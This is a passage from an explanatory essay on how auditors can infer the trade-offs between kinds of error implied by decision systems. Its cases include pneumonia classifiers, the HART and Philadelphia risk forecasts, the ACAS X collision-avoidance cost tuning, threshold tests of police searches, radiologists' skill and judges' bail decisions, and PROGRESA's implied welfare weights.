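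The experiments are stronger evidence of the gap than of its cause. The training set held only about 190 pneumonia images (0.3% of about 64,000), which carry nearly a quarter of the total weight under the 99-to-1 weighting. A network can overfit to 190 images, and that alone could make weighted training worse. The paper considers a related statistical argument, that unweighted estimates are more precise, but rejects it because unweighted scores *without* the adjustment did worse than weighted training. This isn't a strong reply, because unadjusted scores would do badly on a weighted measure however much the model had learned.

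The effect also seems to depend on the task. Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, trained a network on the simpler task of classifying cases as pneumonia or no pneumonia, with ratios of 1, 9 and 99. Autor and colleagues describe the effects in their earlier two-category work as small but consistent with the new ones, and suspect that the problem grows with the number of categories.

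Two detectors can share the same documented ratio of 99 and still differ in how many patients they miss and how many they alarm needlessly, so an auditor cannot read the trade-off achieved from the weight in the code. A model may also fail to apply the ratio, and Autor and colleagues describe a test for this. The auditor finds how often cases with a given score turn out positive, puts that frequency through the formula with the documented weight, and compares the result with the score. After 99-to-1 training, 1% of the images scored 50% should show pneumonia. If 3% do, the model is behaving at that score as though the weight were about 32.

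### Two ratios that officials chose

Public agencies in Philadelphia and in Durham, in north-east England, deliberately chose a ratio and had statisticians build it into a forecast. Both used a random forest, a model in which many decision trees vote on the answer.

Philadelphia's probation and parole department once supervised everyone in much the same way, according to the National Institute of Justice's *Predicting Recidivism Risk* (2013). Richard Berk, a criminologist at the University of Pennsylvania, worked with the department to forecast who would commit serious violence. In a paper on forecasting murder among people on probation and parole, Berk and his colleagues built the costs of false positives and false negatives into the model and kept half the data for testing it. The US Bureau of Justice Assistance says the department itself judged the costs. It considered failing to forecast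 a killing worse than supervising someone more closely than necessary, so it accepted more false positives.

One of the forecasts for this population treated one false negative as being as bad as about 20 false positives. Used as a weight, that ratio means flagging anyone whose risk is above about 5%, so up to 20 of every 21 people flagged near that threshold would not have gone on to commit the violence in question. If the two errors had been weighted equally, the model would have flagged almost nobody, because the crime is so rare that a forecast of "no" is nearly always right. The researchers also tried a conventional regression model, which correctly identified none of the people who went on to offend.

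A ratio like this can describe total errors or the trade-off in a marginal case, and only the second is an exchange rate. One common way to set the cost ratio in a random forest is to adjust the model until it makes, say, 20 false positives for every false negative, which is a ratio of totals. The hypothetical prostate test from earlier misses 60 cancers and causes 90 unnecessary biopsies, a ratio of 1.5, yet a doctor with a 10% cutoff accepts nine unnecessary biopsies to find one more cancer. Autor and colleagues treat the two as the same when they write that a 99-to-1 weight should produce 99 times as many false positives as false negatives. With that weight, an excellent detector would make few errors of either kind, and their ratio need not be 99 to 1.

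By early 2013 the department had used its forecasting system for more than four years, assessing each new probation case at the start.

Durham Constabulary began using the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) in mid-2016, according to the University of Cambridge's *Helping police make custody decisions using artificial intelligence*. HART forecast whether people in custody would commit a serious offence within two years (high risk), only a lesser one (moderate risk) or none (low risk). Suspects forecast as moderate risk could join Checkpoint, a programme that let them avoid prosecution, so someone wrongly forecast as high risk could lose that chance.

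Three categories allow six kinds of error, so the force had to weigh several ratios instead of one. It chose them itself, treating a low-risk forecast for someone who then committed a serious offence as the worst mistake. It aimed to make that error rare while accepting more errors on the side of caution, such as rating a suspect high risk who was not.

Oswald, Grace and colleagues (2018) report in *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* that HART's overall accuracy fell from 68.5% to 62.8% when it was tested on new data. The developers had built the tool from about 104,000 custody events between 2008 and 2012, and they tested it on just under 15,000 from 2013. Among people who did commit a serious offence, the share whom HART had rated high risk fell from 72.6% to 52.7%. A fall in accuracy doesn't by itself change the exchange rate at the margin. But the force got a different balance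 of errors from the one it had approved when the tool was built, and accuracy fell most in the group that mattered most to the force.

Oswald and colleagues proposed a checklist for police algorithms in which forces would justify any precautionary approach to false negatives. Custody officers made their own forecasts alongside HART, agreeing with it only 55.5% of the time and rating most people as moderate risk. Thompson (2022) reported, in *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*, that a later study found the tool slightly better overall than the officers. The force using HART stopped in 2021, after profiling more than 12,000 people with it. According to Fair Trials, a campaign group, the force said this was because of the resources needed to keep refining the model to meet ethical and legal requirements.

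### ACAS X: costs adjusted until the results looked right

Regulators require large passenger aircraft to carry TCAS, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Engineers wrote its rules by hand over several decades. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010), from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, proposed replacing the rules with a cost function. The simplest version adds 1 if an encounter ends in a near collision and λ if the system issues an alert. A computer then works backwards from the moment of closest approach to find the action with the lowest expected cost in every situation. The proposal grew into the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X, or ACAS X.

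Taken at face value, a λ of 0.01 means that one near collision is as bad as 100 alerts. Kochenderfer and colleagues noted that people may find it hard to think in relative costs, and suggested that designers pick whichever λ gives the desired level of safety rather than start from such a judgement. A follow-up report by MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2011) likewise proposed trying different costs and examining the results in simulation.

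Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013), in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, describe how the team produced nine versions of the logic over fifteen months, simulating each one, listing what was unsatisfactory and changing the costs. The first version reversed its own advice, from climb to descend or vice versa, nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one simulated encounter it did so ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The team raised the cost of a reversal and made the cost of any further reversal infinite. They also raised the general cost of an alert and added a cost for advice that differed sharply from what the aircraft was already doing.

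The infinite cost on a second reversal was a way to forbid a behaviour that confuses pilots. Taken literally, it would make a second reversal worse than any number of collisions, which nobody on the team can have believed. The other costs were also chosen partly to produce good behaviour, so an auditor who treats them as statements of value will misinterpret them.

In simulation, the ninth version had a 59% lower risk of near collision than TCAS and about two-thirds fewer reversals. It also gave 59% fewer alerts according to the paper's summary, or 50% fewer according to its main text. MIT Lincoln Laboratory was still testing ACAS X in July 2025, according to its *Can AI replace air traffic controllers* (2025).

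### Reading the rate from the slope

If the raw costs are unreliable, an auditor can examine how the system's behavior changes with them. In the 2010 report, Kochenderfer and colleagues varied λ from 0 to 1 and ran 10,000 simulated encounters at each setting. When the penalty for alerting was low, up to 99% of encounters avoided a near collision, but the system alerted far too often. When the penalty was high, the system stopped alerting, and only about 80% of encounters avoided one. Plotting the rate of near collisions against the rate of alerts gives a curve of the available trade-offs.

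They also proved that no other rule can beat a point on this curve by having fewer near collisions for the same number of alerts, or fewer alerts for the same number of near collisions. Such a rule would have a lower total cost, so the computer would have chosen it instead. At the chosen point, then, a small move along the curve leaves the total cost unchanged:

(fall in near collisions) = λ × (rise in alerts).

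The slope of the curve is therefore λ, and the system accepts 1/λ extra alerts to avoid one more near collision.

The slope and the written cost agree in this simple version but differ in a real system. Suppose the cost function assigns 1 to a near collision, 0.01 to an alert and 0.04 to a reversal, and one alert in four leads to a reversal. The average alert then adds 0.02 to the total, so the system trades about 50 alerts for one near collision, rather than the 100 calculated from the first two values alone.

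The computer also minimises cost in a model of how aircraft and pilots behave, and the model can be wrong. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) reports that an earlier version issued 38% more alerts than TCAS when aircraft approached parallel runways, because the developers had not modelled those approaches. The cost of an alert was the same there as elsewhere, but many more of the alerts were unnecessary. A slope measured on realistic encounters would include those unnecessary alerts, but the cost table does not show them.

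To measure the exchange rate a cost function implies, the auditor raises and lowers the cost of an alert slightly, keeps everything else fixed, and re-optimises the system each time. Suppose the accepted version produces 500 near collisions and 40,000 alerts in a large set of simulated encounters. Lowering the alert cost gives 490 near collisions and 41,500 alerts, and raising it gives 510 and 38,800. The developers passed up both alternatives, so they chose not to avoid 10 near collisions by adding 1,500 alerts, and not to remove 1,200 alerts by allowing 10 more near collisions. Their choice therefore implies that one near collision is as bad as 120 to 150 alerts. The same method works on a classifier, where the auditor moves the cutoff slightly and counts the extra false alarms for each extra case found.

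The exchange rate between near collisions and alerts has to come from comparing neighbouring settings of one system. Comparing ACAS X with TCAS gives no exchange rate, because ACAS X had fewer near collisions and fewer alerts. Holland and colleagues estimated near collisions with a statistical model built from nine months of US radar data, but counted alerts by replaying more than 100,000 recorded encounters. An auditor would have to convert both to a rate per flight hour before calculating the exchange rate. The replay also can't show alerts that ACAS X would give where TCAS gave none, because all the recorded encounters had triggered a TCAS alert.

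Even an accurate slope gives the rate the system applies, which the team might not defend. Holland and colleagues say ACAS X had to do at least as well as TCAS on every measure, so TCAS's balance between safety and alerts helped decide which versions were acceptable. That balance came from rules and settings that engineers had adjusted by hand for decades, and Kochenderfer and colleagues write that by 2010 the justification for some of those rules had been lost.

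## Inferring the rate from decisions and their outcomes

An outside auditor often can't rerun a system with different costs, as the ACAS X team could, and may not know the cutoff either. The auditor may have only a record of decisions and their outcomes, such as which drivers the police searched and what they found. The success rate of those decisions usually isn't the cutoff because, as with Kaiser's alert, the implied exchange rate depends on the marginal case, not the average one. If 30% of searches turn up drugs or weapons, officers made 2.33 fruitless searches for each successful one, but the ratio they would accept in a marginal search is usually different.

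### Average outcomes and marginal cases

*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives a hypothetical example in which white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance, and officers can easily tell which. Officers search anyone whose chance is at least 10%, whatever their race, so their searches succeed 75% of the time with white drivers and 50% of the time with black drivers. Treating these success rates as the search thresholds would imply that officers accept one fruitless search per successful search of black drivers, but only a third of a fruitless search per successful search of white drivers. The actual 10% threshold implies a rate of nine to one for both groups.

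Anyone comparing the two success rates would conclude that officers search black drivers on weaker evidence, although they apply a single standard. This problem, called infra-marginality, arises because the mix of risks in each group determines how far past the cutoff its searched drivers are. An auditor also can't locate a cutoff if no cases lie near it. In this example, no driver has a risk between 1% and 50%, so every cutoff in that range leads to the same searches, and the record is equally consistent with an implied rate of one and a rate of almost 99.

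The economist Gary Becker proposed comparing success rates as a test for discrimination. This outcome test was meant to improve on the benchmark test, which compares how often each group is subject to a decision and fails when the groups differ in ways the researcher can't see. Simoiu and colleagues show that both tests can be wrong in the same case. In their hypothetical example, officers search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, and find contraband on 39% of the red drivers they search and 44% of the blue. Both tests suggest that officers apply a lower cutoff to red drivers. The figures fit cutoffs of 30% for red drivers and 35% for blue, but they fit 30% for red and 25% for blue just as well if the risks of blue drivers are more spread out. The implied rate for blue drivers is then either 1.86 or 3, and the search records aren't enough to determine which.

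One argument supports using the average success rate to estimate the cutoff. In 2001 John Knowles, Nicola Persico and Petra Todd modelled drivers who weigh the gain from carrying contraband against the chance of a search. If one kind of driver were especially worth searching, officers would search them more, and those drivers would carry less until the advantage disappeared. The average success rate would then equal the cutoff. The argument holds only if every driver knows the chance of being searched, which critics have found hard to believe. That assumption might be more realistic for professional fraudsters who probe a bank's filter every day.

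### Outcomes that nobody observes

A judge who jails a defendant never learns whether that defendant would have come back to court. Decisions in other settings also prevent some outcomes from being observed, but the cases affected differ by setting.

| Decision | Outcome visible for | Outcome hidden for |
|---|---|---|
| Search a driver | Drivers the police search | Drivers they let go |
| Jail a defendant before trial | Defendants the judge releases | Defendants the judge jails |
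| Treat a patient for pneumonia | Patients left untreated | Patients on antibiotics |
| Block a payment | Payments the bank approves | Payments it blocks |

Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues faced it in 2018 when they compared New York judges with an algorithm. Estimating the missing outcomes from similar cases with known outcomes is risky. Two defendants may have the same age, charge and record, but the judge may have jailed one because of something said in the courtroom that the data don't include. The released defendant's behaviour then understates the risk the jailed one posed.

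*Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2021) uses random assignment of cases to put limits on the hidden outcomes. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants, and 18 of them miss court. A strict judge, who gets the same mix of defendants, releases 60, and nine of them miss court. If both judges had released everyone, between 18 and 28 in every 100 would have missed court, since anywhere from none to all of the ten defendants the lenient judge jailed might have done so. So between nine and 19 of the strict judge's 40 jailed defendants, or 22.5% to 47.5%, would have missed court.

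These limits concern the average jailed defendant. Inferring the cutoff from averages requires a further assumption, and the studies below differ mainly in which assumption they make.

### The threshold test

Simoiu and colleagues built a test that estimates the cutoff directly. For each traffic stop, it needs the driver's race, the officer's police department, whether the officer carried out a search, and whether the search found anything. They assume that stops unfold in three steps.

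1. The officer sizes up the driver and arrives at a probability p that the driver has contraband. Across drivers of one race in one department, p follows a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 that an average and a measure of spread fully describe.
2. The officer searches if p is at or above the department's cutoff for that race.
3. A search finds contraband with probability p.

Each pairing of race and department has three unknowns, which are the average risk, the spread of the risks and the cutoff. The records supply only two numbers for each pairing, the share of drivers searched and the share of searches that succeed. Four racial groups and 100 departments therefore produce 1,200 unknowns and 800 observations. Simoiu and colleagues cut the unknowns to 606 by assuming that the average and the spread each combine one effect for race and one for the department. They also pull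 the estimates for departments with few stops towards the state average. Their assumption means that races differ in risk by the same relative amount in every department, and the method needs it to separate cutoffs from risks.

They applied the test to 4.5 million stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina between 2009 and 2014. The last two columns of the table convert their results into the number of fruitless searches accepted per successful one, with the naive version for comparison.

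| Drivers | Share searched | Searches that succeed | Estimated cutoff | Rate from the success rate | Rate from the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% | 2.1 | 5.7 |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% | 2.8 | 6.7 |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% | 2.4 | 13.3 |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% | 4.3 | 15.7 |

Searches of black and white drivers succeed at almost the same rate, but the estimated cutoffs imply that officers accept more than twice as many fruitless searches of black drivers as of white drivers for each find. The estimate for black drivers is the least certain, with a 95% interval from 3% to 10%, which corresponds to 32 to nine fruitless searches per find.

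The two kinds of test disagree in Raleigh. Officers there searched 4% of black drivers and 2% of white drivers, and found contraband in 16% of searches of black drivers and 13% of searches of white drivers. By the outcome test, the police were biased against white drivers. The threshold test instead suggests bias against black drivers, with search cutoffs of 6% for black drivers and 9% for white drivers, because the estimated risks of black drivers include more very high values. Simoiu and colleagues prefer the threshold test's result, partly because stops of black drivers were three times as likely to lead to a search prompted by the sight of suspected contraband, and such searches succeed 52% of the time. A few such searches would raise the average success rate without changing the cutoff. The researchers admit that nobody can be sure which test better describes Raleigh.

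Their checks support the gap between groups more strongly than the size of any one rate. The gap remained when they let cutoffs vary at random from stop to stop in simulated data, and when they split the stops by year, time of day, age or gender. When they replaced race with the day of the week or the season, where no bias should appear, they found only small differences. But counting only searches that officers justified by probable cause, a stricter legal standard, raised the white cutoff from 15% to 40%, which lowers the implied rate from 5.7 to 1.5. The cutoff for black drivers rose only from 7% to 8%. The choice of which searches to count therefore doesn't change whether an auditor finds a double standard, but it greatly changes the exchange rate.

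Two further explanations for a lower cutoff, neither involving bias, can't be ruled out from the records. Officers may suspect more serious contraband when they stop black and Hispanic drivers, and a search for cocaine may justify a lower cutoff than a search for marijuana. A search may also take fewer resources in a heavily policed neighbourhood.

Researchers have since applied the test to tens of millions of stops across the United States, according to *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (2017). *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (2017) describes it as a hybrid of the benchmark and outcome tests because it uses both search rates and success rates. The test assumes that officers' probability estimates are correct on average. If officers overestimate how often black drivers carry contraband, they will search drivers whose actual chance of carrying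 it is low, and the mistake will show up as a low cutoff.

### Radiologists who differ in skill

Comparing people who receive similar cases can be a simpler way to find the marginal case, if they rank cases by risk in the same order. For every 100 defendants, the lenient judge above released 30 more than the strict one, and nine more missed court. If both judges rank defendants in the same order, those 30 lie between the two judges' cutoffs. Their average risk is 30%, so the strict judge's cutoff is at most 30% and the lenient judge's is at least 30%. The strict judge therefore accepts at least 2.33 needless detentions to prevent one missed court date, and the lenient judge accepts at most 2.33. The inference fails if one judge is better than the other at predicting who will return to court.

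Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019) show in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* how badly this inference can fail. They studied about 5.5 million chest X-rays taken from 1999 to 2015 in emergency departments at 104 stations (local units) of the US Veterans Health Administration. A patient's X-ray usually goes to whichever radiologist is on call, so assignment within a station and time slot is close to random. They count a pneumonia as missed when a patient goes home without the diagnosis and receives it within ten days. Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise the chance of a pneumonia diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%.

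If all radiologists were equally skilled, those who diagnose more would miss fewer cases. Each extra diagnosis would catch at most one more pneumonia, so misses should fall by between zero and one. In the data, misses instead rose by about 0.29 for each extra diagnosis. At the 44 stations where patients' ages were evenly balanced across radiologists, the figure was 0.34, so uneven assignment of patients is unlikely to explain the rise. The standard analysis, which assumes equal skill, would absurdly imply that diagnosing pneumonia and giving antibiotics makes patients more likely to come back with pneumonia.

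Differences in skill alone can produce this pattern. Suppose ten of 100 patients have pneumonia. A perfect reader diagnoses exactly those ten. A weaker reader can only sort the patients into 40 with a 20% risk and 60 with a 3.3% risk. If both readers use a cutoff of 13%, the weaker one diagnoses 40 patients and still misses two. Both readers place the same value on a missed pneumonia, but an auditor who looked only at diagnosis rates would conclude that the weaker reader feared a miss far more.

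Chan and colleagues separate skill from preference using a trade-off curve like the one for ACAS X. Each curve represents a level of skill, and a radiologist's catches and false alarms show which curve they are on and where. The slope at that point gives the exchange rate, which reflects the radiologist's preference. Each radiologist supplies only one point, so the rest of the curve has to come from a model. Chan and colleagues assume that the severity of the disease and the radiologist's impression of it both follow bell curves, and that skill is the correlation between severity and impression.

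The average correlation is 0.85, ranging from 0.76 at the 10th percentile to 0.93 at the 90th. On average, radiologists treat a missed pneumonia as 6.71 times as bad as a needless diagnosis, ranging from 5.60 to 7.91. This ratio is defined the same way as the implied rate here, so it corresponds to a cutoff of about 13%. The 99-to-1 weight in the pneumonia experiments by Autor and colleagues, which used a different set of X-rays, is almost 15 times as large.

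Giving every radiologist average skill would remove 39% of the variation in diagnosis rates and 78% of the variation in misses. Giving everyone the same preference would remove 29% of the variation in diagnosis rates and have no significant effect on misses. In simulations, imposing one fixed cutoff on every radiologist's reading of the images made outcomes slightly worse overall, because the harm from more misses outweighed the benefit of fewer false alarms. Pairing radiologists at random and pooling what they see closed up to 35% of the gap between current practice and perfect diagnosis.

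The finding that skill varies is more secure than the 6.71 estimate because it follows from misses rising with diagnoses and doesn't require assuming bell curves. In a later version of the paper, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2021) say that skill and preference are only "partially identified" in standard settings. They rank pairs of radiologists by the rule that one with both more diagnoses and more misses than the other must be less skilled. Quantifying preference requires the full model, as well as estimates of how common pneumonia is and what share of the X-rays were unrelated to it.

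In this study, "preference" also includes outside incentives as well as values. Chan and colleagues point out that a radiologist with a mistaken view of their own skill would look the same as one with unusual preferences. For example, an overconfident radiologist who trusts a faint impression too much can make the same decisions as someone who cares less about missing a case.

### When no preference can explain the decisions

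Rambachan asks whether any preferences could justify a judge's decisions if the judge predicted risk accurately. The judge may know things that the records omit. He does not estimate the judge's actual preferences.

The test uses the average risks of released and jailed groups to bound the judge's cutoff. A judge with a consistent cutoff releases people below it and jails people above it, so the average risk of any released group must be at or below the cutoff, and the average risk of any jailed group at or above it. If the riskiest released group misses court 20% of the time, and the safest jailed group would have missed court at most 35% of the time, the cutoff lies between 20% and 35%. The judge's implied rate is then between 1.86 and 4 needless detentions per missed court date prevented. If instead a released group misses court 40% of the time and a jailed group would have missed it at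 most 25% of the time, the cutoff would have to be at least 40% and at most 25%. No exchange rate fits these decisions, so the judge must be misjudging the risks.

This conclusion depends on two conditions, and Rambachan proves that the test is uninformative if either is missing. First, the auditor needs some limit on how the jailed defendants would have behaved, such as the one that random assignment supplies. Otherwise the judge's private information could have been perfect. Second, the auditor must rule out some of the recorded characteristics as reasons for valuing outcomes differently. If a judge may care more about jailing a 24-year-old with two prior arrests than a 27-year-old with one, and may have a different preference for every other combination of facts, some set of preferences can explain almost any pattern of decisions. Rambachan suggests justifying the exclusions by established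 research practice, by law or social norms, or by trying several sets and reporting how the answer changes.

Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) took the last approach in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, a report for the University of Chicago Crime Lab. They examined the 25 judges who heard the most cases in New York City between November 2008 and November 2013, 243,118 cases in all. They trained a model to predict who would miss court, divided defendants into ten bands of predicted risk, and applied the test to each judge.

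| What may affect how the judge values outcomes | Judges who fail the test | Judges who fail after correction for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the defendant | 12 of 25 | 6 of 25 |
| Race | 12 of 25 | 6 of 25 |
| Race and age | 12 of 25 | 5 of 25 |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 14 of 25 | 8 of 25 |

The correction matters because a 5% test applied to 25 faultless judges would flag about one of them. After the correction, 20% to 32% of the judges made decisions that no permitted preferences could explain. In theory, this share should never rise when judges are permitted more reasons, since extra reasons can only excuse more decisions. The rise to 32% in the last row probably comes from the estimation, because each version of the test permits different characteristics, which changes the risk predictions.

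Where the estimates were precise enough to tell, the judges who failed reacted too little to differences in risk between the safest and riskiest defendants. Each judge's largest violation fell in the two lowest or two highest bands of predicted risk, and most involved black defendants. In the middle bands, every judge's decisions passed. In Rambachan's analysis of the same courts, handing only the extreme cases to an algorithm was never worse than the judges' own decisions and sometimes better. Handing over all the cases could be better or worse, depending on how the harm of jail compares with the harm of missed court dates.

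A judge who fails the test might still have a reason that it doesn't allow for. Rambachan and Ludwig give the example of family circumstances, which New York's data leave out. If these made a defendant more likely to miss court and also made jail more harmful, a judge might reasonably release that defendant. Judges may also care about more than court dates. At least 64% of the judges failed when the test counted rearrest as well as failure to appear, and at least 20% failed when it let them weigh failure to appear, non-violent crime and violent crime separately. Passing doesn't show that a judge predicts well, since the test detects only mistakes that no permitted preference could produce. The results also cover only New York's busiest judges and predate its 2019 bail reform.

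### Mistakes that look like values

An implied rate that nobody would defend may come from a wrong prediction, as when a judge reacts too little to differences in risk. Suppose a judge thinks preventing one absence from court is worth 2.33 needless detentions, and so jails anyone whose risk of absence seems to be at least 30%. The judge overestimates the risk in a low-risk group, where defendants who seem to be at 30% actually miss court 20% of the time, and underestimates it in a high-risk group, where such defendants miss court 45% of the time. An auditor would calculate rates of four for the first group and 1.2 for the second, and might conclude that the judge cares more about avoiding needless detentions in the high-risk group, when the judge applied the same rate to both groups and misjudged their risks.

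Unusual values and mistaken beliefs call for different remedies. Someone who holds an unusual value will make the same decision after seeing the true frequencies, while someone who was mistaken should change it. An auditor can therefore show decision-makers what happened in their past marginal cases and see whether their decisions change. Surveys that ask people to weigh jail against crime offer another check, one that doesn't rely on the decisions themselves. Mistakes still do harm, since a driver whom an officer searches on a 7% chance undergoes the same search whether the officer is prejudiced or misinformed.

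### Which methods work for software

A fraud filter or a pretrial algorithm is easier to study than a judge in some ways. An auditor who has all its inputs knows everything it used, whereas a judge also forms impressions in court. If it applies one cutoff, there is no variation between officers to model. But infra-marginality is just as much of a problem. A bank's blocked payments may be fraudulent more often in one country than in another even if the filter uses the same cutoff for both.

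The threshold test can work for software that makes decisions across many branches or regions, which take the place of police departments in the test. It is most useful to an auditor who has only decisions and outcomes. If the auditor also has the scores, a calibration check near the cutoff is better because it doesn't assume any particular curve.

Chan and colleagues list three conditions for reusing their method. Cases must reach decision-makers more or less at random, the aim must be to match decisions to an underlying fact, and that fact must become known after at least one of the decisions. The first condition fails when one program decides every case. It can hold when a company splits its customers at random between two versions of a model, or when several vendors' systems receive similar cases. The company can also move the cutoff and trace the whole trade-off curve, which is very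 hard to do with a radiologist.

Rambachan's test is more conclusive for an automated system, because no private information could explain an odd decision. If a filter approves a group of payments of which 8% are fraudulent and blocks a group of which at most 4% would have been, no single exchange rate explains both decisions. The auditor must still decide which inputs may change the stakes. The size of a payment plausibly should, because a $5,000 fraud is worse than a $5 one, whereas the customer's browser affects only the risk. The auditor can ask the operator to list these inputs in writing before the audit begins. If a system weighs several outcomes at once, as ranking systems usually do, the auditor must also recover its weights.

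Rerunning the system on altered inputs is most useful for finding marginal cases. The auditor takes real payments that the filter approved, slightly changes one input, such as the time since the customer's last purchase, and keeps the payments that the filter now blocks. These payments were close to the cutoff, and their outcomes are known because the bank approved them. If 24 out of 400 proved fraudulent, the cutoff is near 6% and the implied rate is near 16. With a sample of that size, the rate could be from about 11 to 26. A small change to an input can also cause a big change in risk, so the auditor should try several inputs and check that they give similar rates.

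Reruns also allow comparisons that are impossible with human decision-makers. A police officer can't meet the same driver once as a white man and once as a black man, but an auditor can submit the same application twice with only the applicant's race or postcode changed. If the decision changes, that input influenced it directly. Even if it doesn't, the system may still treat the groups differently through other inputs correlated with race, so the auditor has to change those as well. Altered cases can become unrealistic, like a 19-year-old with 30 years of credit history, and the system's response to them is weak evidence of how it treats actual applicants.

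A rerun shows what the system would have decided, but not what would have happened if a blocked payment had gone through. The direct solution is to let through a small random share of cases just above the cutoff and record the outcomes. A bank can do this with payments if it accepts a few frauds. A hospital couldn't withhold an urgent response from patients above its risk cutoff just to test the cutoff, so its auditors would have to rely on cases just below it, or on hospitals that use different cutoffs.

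## Inferring how a ranking weighs people and outcomes

One number describes how a fraud filter's cutoff trades off its two kinds of error. Many systems instead rank people for something scarce, such as a cash grant or a place in a treatment programme, and the benefit may change several parts of their lives. Such a ranking implies a weight for each person and for each outcome, such as a child's health or a family's spending. *What Do Policies Value?* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) presents a way to estimate both sets of weights and applies it to PROGRESA, an anti-poverty programme that the Mexican government began in 1997.

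### Why one ranking fits three sets of values

Their model assumes that a household's place depends on how much good the benefit would do there, by the rule's own measure. For each household,

value of helping = w × (b₁ × effect on consumption + b₂ × effect on health + b₃ × effect on schooling + a).

The welfare weight, w, is how much the rule counts a gain to this household relative to the same gain to another, and it can depend on characteristics such as income or family size. Each b is the weight on one outcome, and a is the value of giving the benefit regardless of its effects. Households with a higher total value rank higher, apart from random errors.

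Suppose a ranking implies that helping a poor family is worth twice as much as helping a richer one. The welfare weight behind that factor of two depends on how much each family gains.

| Gain to a poor family | Gain to a richer family | Implied weight on the poor family, relative to the richer one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2 |
| 20 | 10 | 1 |
| 40 | 10 | 0.5 |

The same ranking could therefore reflect a preference for the poor, equal concern for everyone, or a preference for the rich, and an auditor who has only the ranking can't tell which.

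### Estimating the gains, then the weights

The first stage estimates how much each household benefits from the transfers, using PROGRESA's randomized rollout. Administrators picked 320 of 506 villages at random to join in summer 1998, and the other 186 joined in 2000. Björkegren and colleagues compare the two groups and estimate that the transfers raised household consumption by about 16% and cut sick days by 0.165 per young child, but hardly changed school days missed. They let each effect vary with the household's characteristics, which gives a predicted gain for every household. Indigenous households gained the most in consumption.

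The second stage searches for the weights that make the actual ranking most probable. The model gives each household a chance of coming first that rises with the value of helping it. It then removes the top household, does the same for second place, and continues down the list. With two households, a gap of one unit in value puts the higher-value one first about 73% of the time. A ranking gives only an order, so the sizes of the weights depend partly on this assumption about how often errors put a lower-value household ahead.

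A further assumption separates the weights on people from the weights on outcomes. If every characteristic that affected a household's gain could also affect its welfare weight, the welfare weights alone could explain the ranking, and the outcome weights could all be zero. Björkegren and colleagues therefore assume that some details, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34, affect a household's gain but not its welfare weight. Two households that differ only in such details have the same welfare weight, so their places in the ranking show which gains count. An auditor who doubts this assumption can fix one set of weights, for example by counting all households equally, and estimate the other.

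### What PROGRESA's ranking implied

PROGRESA's designers did not have to state any of these weights. They classed households as poor or not poor by income per person, then used characteristics such as housing materials and occupation to build a score that approximated this classification. Communities reviewed the resulting lists, and a small number of households changed status.

The table converts the estimates of Björkegren and colleagues into multipliers. A figure of 1.10 means that the characteristic raises a household's weight by 10%. The first column assumes all households gain equally, so it describes only the ranking. The second accounts for differences in their gains. The third applies the same method to a revised score from 2003, and the last comes from a survey of Mexican residents.

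| Characteristic | Ranking alone, 1999 | Implied weight, 1999 | Implied weight, 2003 | Residents, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | 1.83 | 0.84 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| Twice the income | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| One more member | 1.12 | 1.11 | 1.09 | 1.02 |
| Head ten years older | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 1.04 |
| Head finished middle school | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.94 |

Indigenous households ranked much higher than similar households, but their implied welfare weight was about 16% lower, with a 95% interval from 4% to 20% lower. Their larger gains more than account for their higher ranks. Someone who compared only the ranks would have concluded that the programme favoured them, and VoxDev's *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026) points out that critics who accused the programme of ethnic favouritism would miss the role of these gains. Gains explain much less of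 the priority for poor and large families, whose multipliers barely change between the first two columns.

It is less certain that indigenous households had a *lower* weight than that the ranking exaggerates their weight. When Björkegren and colleagues measured consumption in pesos instead of logarithms, the weight became positive, though still small compared with the others. It was also positive when they used only the yes-or-no eligibility decision instead of the full ranking. In both checks it stayed well below what the ranking alone would suggest.

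They find the programme's values broadly similar to the residents', which overstates the match. The survey asked 429 people to choose between hypothetical households, changing the terms until each person switched. The median answers slightly favour indigenous households, while the 1999 score implies the opposite. Residents gave households with an educated head only slightly less weight, while the score halved it. Residents leaned towards poorer and larger families, as the score did, but neither estimate is precise enough to rule out no preference. The survey also took place 24 years after the score.

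With the same outcome weights, counting every household equally would have moved indigenous households even further up the list. Valuing only school attendance would have put richer and smaller families first. Yet average consumption differs by only about 2.5% between the best and the worst of the six rankings that the paper compares. An audit of average results alone would miss most of the differences between them.

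### Weights on consumption, sick days and school

If receiving the transfer at all has a weight of 1, the estimated weight on log consumption is 6.07. At that rate, receiving the transfer counts as much as an extra 23 pesos of consumption per person per month. The weights on the children's outcomes are estimated far less precisely. A missed school day has a weight of −0.48, with an interval from −1.33 to −0.03. A sick day has a weight of −0.05, with an interval from −0.52 to 0.56, so the data are consistent with a rule that counts sick days as either bad or good.

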